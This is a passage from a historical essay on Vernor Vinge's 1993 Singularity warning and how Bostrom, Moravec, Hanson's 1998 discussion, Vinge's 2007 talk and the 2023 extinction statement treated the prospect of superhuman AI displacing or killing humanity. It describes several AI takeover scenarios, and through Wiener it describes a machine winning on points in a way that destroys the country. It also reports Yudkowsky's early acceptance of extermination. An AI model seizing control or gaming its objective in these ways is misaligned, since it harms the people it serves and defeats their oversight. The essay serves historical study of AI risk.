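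This argument adds a cause that Vinge leaves out. Competition could produce a mind that cares only about its job, even if nobody designs one. Bostrom thinks the only way to prevent this may be a single authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, which could tax the others to support the hobbyists. But a repressive world government is also on his list of shrieks, so an authority strong enough to prevent the third of Vinge's outcomes could bring about the second.

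Bostrom cites Vinge's essay only as one of seven works on superintelligence, next to the passage about bad programming. He cites Drexler for the dangers of nanotechnology, not for the idea that states might discard their people. The citations show that he knew Vinge's essay when he wrote about superintelligence, but not that he took the definition or the four classes from it. Unlike Vinge, he also gave a probability: he thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

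### Risks of vast suffering

An existential risk is mainly a risk of losing something good, but some later writers have worried more about futures that contain something terrible. In 2016 David Althaus and Lukas Gloor defined risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, as risks of far more suffering than all that has occurred on Earth so far. Bostrom had already allowed for such futures when he wrote that a world shaped by one selfish digital mind might be "worse than worthless", but he classed that world as a shriek, along with much milder failures.

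Vinge's human equivalents could easily reach the necessary scale. Eight thousand minds running a million times faster than a human mind would experience as much subjective time in a year as eight billion people. In 2017 Kaj Sotala and Gloor discussed the danger that a superintelligence might create great numbers of small programs that suffer while they do useful work. This idea is very close to Vinge's, but they may not have taken it from him.

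This is a real danger only if programs can feel. Searle's argument about understanding makes little difference to whether machines could outdo people, but the question behind it, whether running a program can ever be enough to produce a mind, matters a great deal here. If it is never enough, Vinge's components cannot suffer. The future might still be a whimper, because it would have lost everything people value. If the components are conscious but content, the future might be a whimper without being an s-risk. Extinction usually falls outside the definition of an s-risk, unless great suffering comes before it or continues among other minds.

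### Vinge's best case

At the end of the essay, Vinge supposes that people could have whatever they wanted from the Singularity. They would become their own successors and remember their roots, progress would continue, and their lives might last as long as the universe. But he argues that a mind that stayed the same size could not live for ever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop". To keep living, it would have to grow, and it might eventually feel very little for the person it had been.

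He also expects superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink to suit the problem at hand. Vinge writes that this future can be seen as a place where people "can truly know one another", but also as much like the worst case he described earlier. He does not explain the resemblance, but in both futures minds of human size become parts of something larger, and a person who merges with friends might look much the same from outside as a worker trapped inside a larger mind.

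Vinge concludes that the new era may be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds with only slow connections between them. This seems to undercut his warning, because if good and evil do not apply after the Singularity, it is hard to see how he can call the Post-Human era "pretty bad" or why anyone should try to bring about a better version of it.

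The best reply is that extinction would kill people who are alive before the change. They are ordinary, separate minds, so ordinary ethics applies to killing them, whatever their successors might think. The same is true of citizens whom a government discards. Vinge also expects some ethical ideas to survive into the new era. He mentions Good's rule and, as a possibility, rules that would use the speed of the connection between two minds to decide where one self ends and another begins.

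The reply works less well for the minds used as components. Nobody thinks that a brain exploits its own neurons, but a person locked inside a machine and forced to work would be a victim. A human equivalent with a very fast connection to a larger mind might resemble either the neuron or the prisoner. If it suffers, its pain is bad wherever the boundary between it and the larger mind lies. If it is content, whether it is exploited depends on whether it is somebody at all, and Vinge had only begun to think about how to decide that.

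## Earlier warnings, first reactions and later citation

For 130 years before Vinge spoke in Ohio, writers had been predicting that machines would overtake people, but few expected people to die out.

### Earlier warnings

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would end up ruling the world, with people in the position of horses and dogs. But he expected people to survive, because the machines would need human care and would look after the people who tended them. He thought people would probably live better as domestic animals than they did already. Vinge also compared people to animals, but found the comparison much less reassuring.

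Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. On BBC radio the same year, he compared this to the possibility of pigs or rats superseding humanity. He spoke of danger and humiliation but did not say what would happen to people.

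In 1960 Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, gave the warning that most resembles modern ones. He wrote that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, people had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. His example was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the scoring leaves out something the country cares about, the machine might win on points in a way that destroys the country. Wiener was describing the loss of a nation, which a machine could cause without being more intelligent than people.

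I. J. Good hoped an ultraintelligent machine would save humanity. His 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Vinge was therefore right to complain that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences of his idea. Good apparently came to agree. The journalist James Barrat reports that in autobiographical notes from 1998, Good suspected that "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should be "extinction".

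Hans Moravec, who spoke at the same symposium as Vinge, had already foreseen in *Mind Children* (1988) a world in which the human race has been "swept away by the tide of cultural change" and its artificial descendants have taken over. He thought of the machines as humanity's children and was content for them to inherit, so he did not mean this as a warning.

Two other works did present extinction as a disaster. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and kill every human but one. Eric Drexler wrote in 1986 that tiny self-copying machines could destroy all life on Earth within days. But Čapek was writing fiction, and Drexler's machines would not need intelligence to cause extinction.

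Vinge wrote about the Singularity in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". That prediction was mainly about losing our understanding of the world, and he raised darker possibilities, including human extinction, in 1993.

Vinge's 1993 warning was early but not the first. The idea that machines might rule people was old, Good had described runaway growth in machine intelligence, and Moravec had described a world without humans. Vinge combined these ideas in a work of non-fiction, gave a date for superhuman intelligence within his listeners' lifetimes, and treated extinction as something to fear.

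### Reactions at the symposium

Vinge gave his talk on 30 March 1993 and took part in a discussion session the same day. The notes on that session in NASA's published proceedings do not mention extinction, but they are only two paragraphs long, so somebody may have asked about it without the note-taker recording it. Rob Fisher, a sculptor at Carnegie Mellon University, talked about designing sculptures on computers, which he saw as an example of the partnership between people and machines that Vinge had recommended. Others wondered whether the Internet would divide society into those with access and those without. Vinge and one participant answered that public access was growing, and gave the Cleveland Freenet as an example.

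The subject did come up the next day, in a workshop that Moravec led. Marc Millis of NASA took the notes and connected it to Vinge's Singularity. He wrote that the big question was what happens if people create something more intelligent than themselves, and asked, "Does humanity survive?" He also asked whether people would become pets or livestock.

Moravec's paper for the workshop, "Pigs in Cyberspace", describes one way for humans to disappear. Intelligent machines spread through space and compete for territory. As free territory runs out, they use matter more efficiently, until almost all of it is doing useful computation. People can join them by moving their minds into computers, but a human mind goes mad without a body and surroundings, so the computer has to simulate those too. Moravec guessed that a mind would take up about 10<sup>15</sup> bits and that the body and surroundings would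 need a thousand times more. A person would therefore use about 99.9 per cent of their storage for things an artificial mind would not need.

He compared such a person to a diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, people would first give up the simulated body and then replace parts of their minds with programs bought from the machines. The mind left at the end "could in no sense be considered any longer human". In this story, humans disappear because each person makes a series of sensible purchases, without anyone being attacked.

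In the discussion, Moravec also imagined a much quicker version, in which the machines make a deal to use all of Earth's raw materials, including human bodies, and give people a pleasant simulated world in return. The audience questioned whether practically immortal minds would still compete, since they might get bogged down in bureaucracy, or become addicted to artificial pleasures and leave everyone else alone. These are good objections to the claim that all such minds would expand, but Moravec's argument depends only on some of them expanding, because those that expand the most will end up with most of the territory.

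Moravec sounded more reassuring in the panel discussion. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked what purpose computers smarter than people would have, and Moravec answered that they would compete against each other. When Vinge pointed out that Moravec had not said they would compete against people, Moravec replied, "No, we are out of the game." He meant that people would retire, not die out. Companies would automate every job, including the president's, and their taxes would support everyone.

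He then said that these companies would eventually do most of their business in space, where dealings with people would be a tiny part of it. This makes the retirement look insecure, because people would depend on taxes from companies that were far more capable than they were and no longer needed them as workers or customers.

Carol Stoker, who studied Mars for NASA, objected most directly. If people were going to build machines within fifty years that would put them out of business, she asked, "is that where we want to be?" Myron Krueger, the virtual-reality pioneer, thought people would always invent things to do. But he admitted that they were competing to reach a "place you don't want to go", and Stoker interrupted him as he began to say what would happen to anyone who did not get there first. Moravec expected people to live rather like hunter-gatherers, with robots providing the food.

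None of the panellists mentioned human extinction. They worried that people would lose their work and their purpose, and mostly assumed that everyone would still be alive. The only killing they discussed was of a higher intelligence by people. Krueger said "We would kill it" when someone in the audience asked what people would do if they recognised one.

### The 1998 discussion

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson organised a more thorough examination of Vinge's idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to test the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open discussion by email followed. Good, Drexler and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, all of whom Vinge had drawn on in his paragraph about extinction, were invited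 but did not contribute.

Most of the thirteen discussed whether there would be runaway progress and whether people could understand what followed. None of them quoted the sentence on extinction. The science-fiction writer David Brin treated self-destruction as an alternative to the Singularity, and asked whether artificial successors might think of themselves as human. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, doubted that superintelligent machines would necessarily want what people have. He pointed out that humans and bacteria both have some claim to dominate the Earth because they live in different ways.

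Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, was the only one to discuss extermination at length, and he was prepared to accept it. He did not know whether the new minds would improve people or take them apart "for spare atoms", but he would side with the new minds if he had to choose. He reasoned that if moral questions have true answers, a greater intelligence will be better at finding them, and that if it exterminated people, it would have reasons they would agree with if they were intelligent enough. He admitted that if moral questions do not have true answers, he "could be suicidally wrong".

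Yudkowsky later reversed his position and became one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His 1998 comment is easy to miss because the shortened reprint, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), does not list him among its eight authors.

Vinge discussed extinction more in his replies than the commenters did. He told Brin that the Singularity "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity", and he thought that people might well destroy themselves without it. He conceded to Nielsen that people and superhuman minds might coexist, perhaps because the superhuman minds preferred to live on the surface of a neutron star. But he added that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck on Earth with everyone else.

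Vinge's reply to Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, describes how extinction could happen, which the 1993 essay does not. He imagines two countries with military programmes to build a superhuman intelligence. Each believes that whoever succeeds first will win for good, and each spies on the other with ever better technology. The race speeds up until its last stage takes only hours, and both sides take enormous risks. "That might be a real extinction event," he wrote. The danger comes from rivalry between people, which was also why he thought nobody could prevent the Singularity. He told another commenter that a slow transition would be much safer, and that he hoped for one.

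Vinge ended his replies with a short essay from 1996 that partly retracted his most frightening passage from 1993. He wrote that many people fear the Post-Human era because they think of how humans treat animals, a comparison he had made himself. He now thought bacteria were a better model, an idea he had already raised on the 1993 panel. Bacteria exchange genes across a very wide range of types, so even the losers of a competition often contribute something to later solutions. Superhuman minds that could share and merge their contents might compete in the same way. Such a world would still be frightening, because nobody in it would have a lasting self, but "it need not be one of cold extinction".

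This is more hopeful, but it does not resolve the original worry. Bacteria can share genes because they are all built in much the same way. Humans could take part only if their minds could connect to the others, and people who stayed as they were would still be in the position of the animals.

During the email discussion, Vinge said he was committed only to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years and that it would make progress harder to understand. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, passed on to the list his words that the form of the new world was otherwise "not at all specified or restricted", which left extinction as one possibility among many.

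### Which sentence later writers quoted

Either the sentence on extinction or one in the abstract could serve as the warning in Vinge's essay. The sentence in the abstract, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended," sounds much more certain, but it could come true without anybody dying if humans lost control of events or turned into something else.

The sentence from the abstract became the better known. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, opened his comment in the 1998 collection with it. Bostrom (2009) also quotes it in *The Future of Humanity*, changing "Shortly after" to "Shortly thereafter". He divides possible futures into extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau and posthumanity, and quotes Vinge under posthumanity, which is a fair reading of the abstract. But in his section on extinction, Bostrom counts only about three serious books and one major paper on the subject in recent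 years, and Vinge's essay is not among them, so a reader would not learn there that Vinge had named extinction too.

In his earlier paper on existential risks, Bostrom cites the essay without quoting it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a long 2010 analysis of the Singularity, credits Vinge with introducing the term and lists "an end to the human race," in his own words, among the dangers.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, also brought the fear of extinction to a wide public with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. Its subtitle is a warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threaten "to make humans an endangered species". Joy (2000) dates his unease to the day in 1998 when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The End of the World*, a web page by a computer scientist at the University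 of Michigan, lists Vinge's essay and Joy's next to each other as reading on technological threats.

Some errors about the essay's history came from people close to it. In his introduction to the 1998 collection, Hanson called the 1993 essay Vinge's first article on the subject, overlooking his earlier one in *Omni*. The list of workshops in the NASA proceedings gives Vinge's affiliation as the University of California, but he taught at San Diego State. A form at the back gives the symposium's location as NASA's Lewis Research Center, but the foreword correctly gives it as a Holiday Inn.

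### Vinge's view in 2007

By February 2007, when he gave a talk on futures without a Singularity, Vinge seemed less afraid of the machines themselves. According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, he was not convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity. He thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, since human minds can work without a huge network. Vinge answered "about four hours" when the host asked how long AIs would be intelligent enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them.

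The answer is funny, but it exposes a weakness in his reassurance. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one would do more than 450 years of thinking in four hours. The reassurance also depends on machines becoming wiser as they become more intelligent. Bostrom had argued in 1998 that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and keeping a human backup would help with only some of them.

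The extinction in the talk itself follows a nuclear war, not the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In a scenario called "A Return to MADness", after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, AI never arrives and environmental problems get worse. Countries return to threatening each other with nuclear weapons, and on one "bad afternoon" they use them. The survivors go back to the Stone Age, and the human race gradually dies out.

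In his notes for the talk, Vinge was sceptical of the best-known claims about nuclear winter, but he took the danger very seriously. He could think of no other threat "where our genius is so explicitly aimed at our own destruction". The scenario he found most plausible was a long cycle of disasters and recoveries, and he thought the worst of those disasters could probably kill everyone on Earth. He believed the best protection was to build settlements in space that could survive without help from Earth, which would require launches at least ten times cheaper. He was already interested in this in 1993, when Landis asked the panel which technology each of them would like to have immediately and Vinge chose a cheap way to put heavy loads into orbit.

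Vinge's view of the Singularity is more complicated than the famous quotations suggest, because he thought it might kill everyone but that a future without it might too. In his nuclear war scenario, he thought a Singularity might have solved the environmental problems that led to the war.

### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023, thirty years after Vinge's talk, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

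Like Vinge's sentence, the statement gives no probability and does not explain how extinction would happen. These omissions made it easier for people with different fears to sign. The statement covers only AI, while Vinge was also thinking of enhanced people and networks. It also gives no date, whereas Vinge had tied his warning to the next thirty years.

The larger difference is in what Vinge and the signatories thought people could do. Vinge thought nobody could stop the event and hoped at best to nudge it, while the signatories treat extinction as a risk that governments and companies can reduce, as they try to do with nuclear war. Several signatories were also running the companies competing to build the technology. The statement covers only extinction, so it leaves out the outcome Vinge thought might be scarier, in which minds much like human ones survive as parts of something else.
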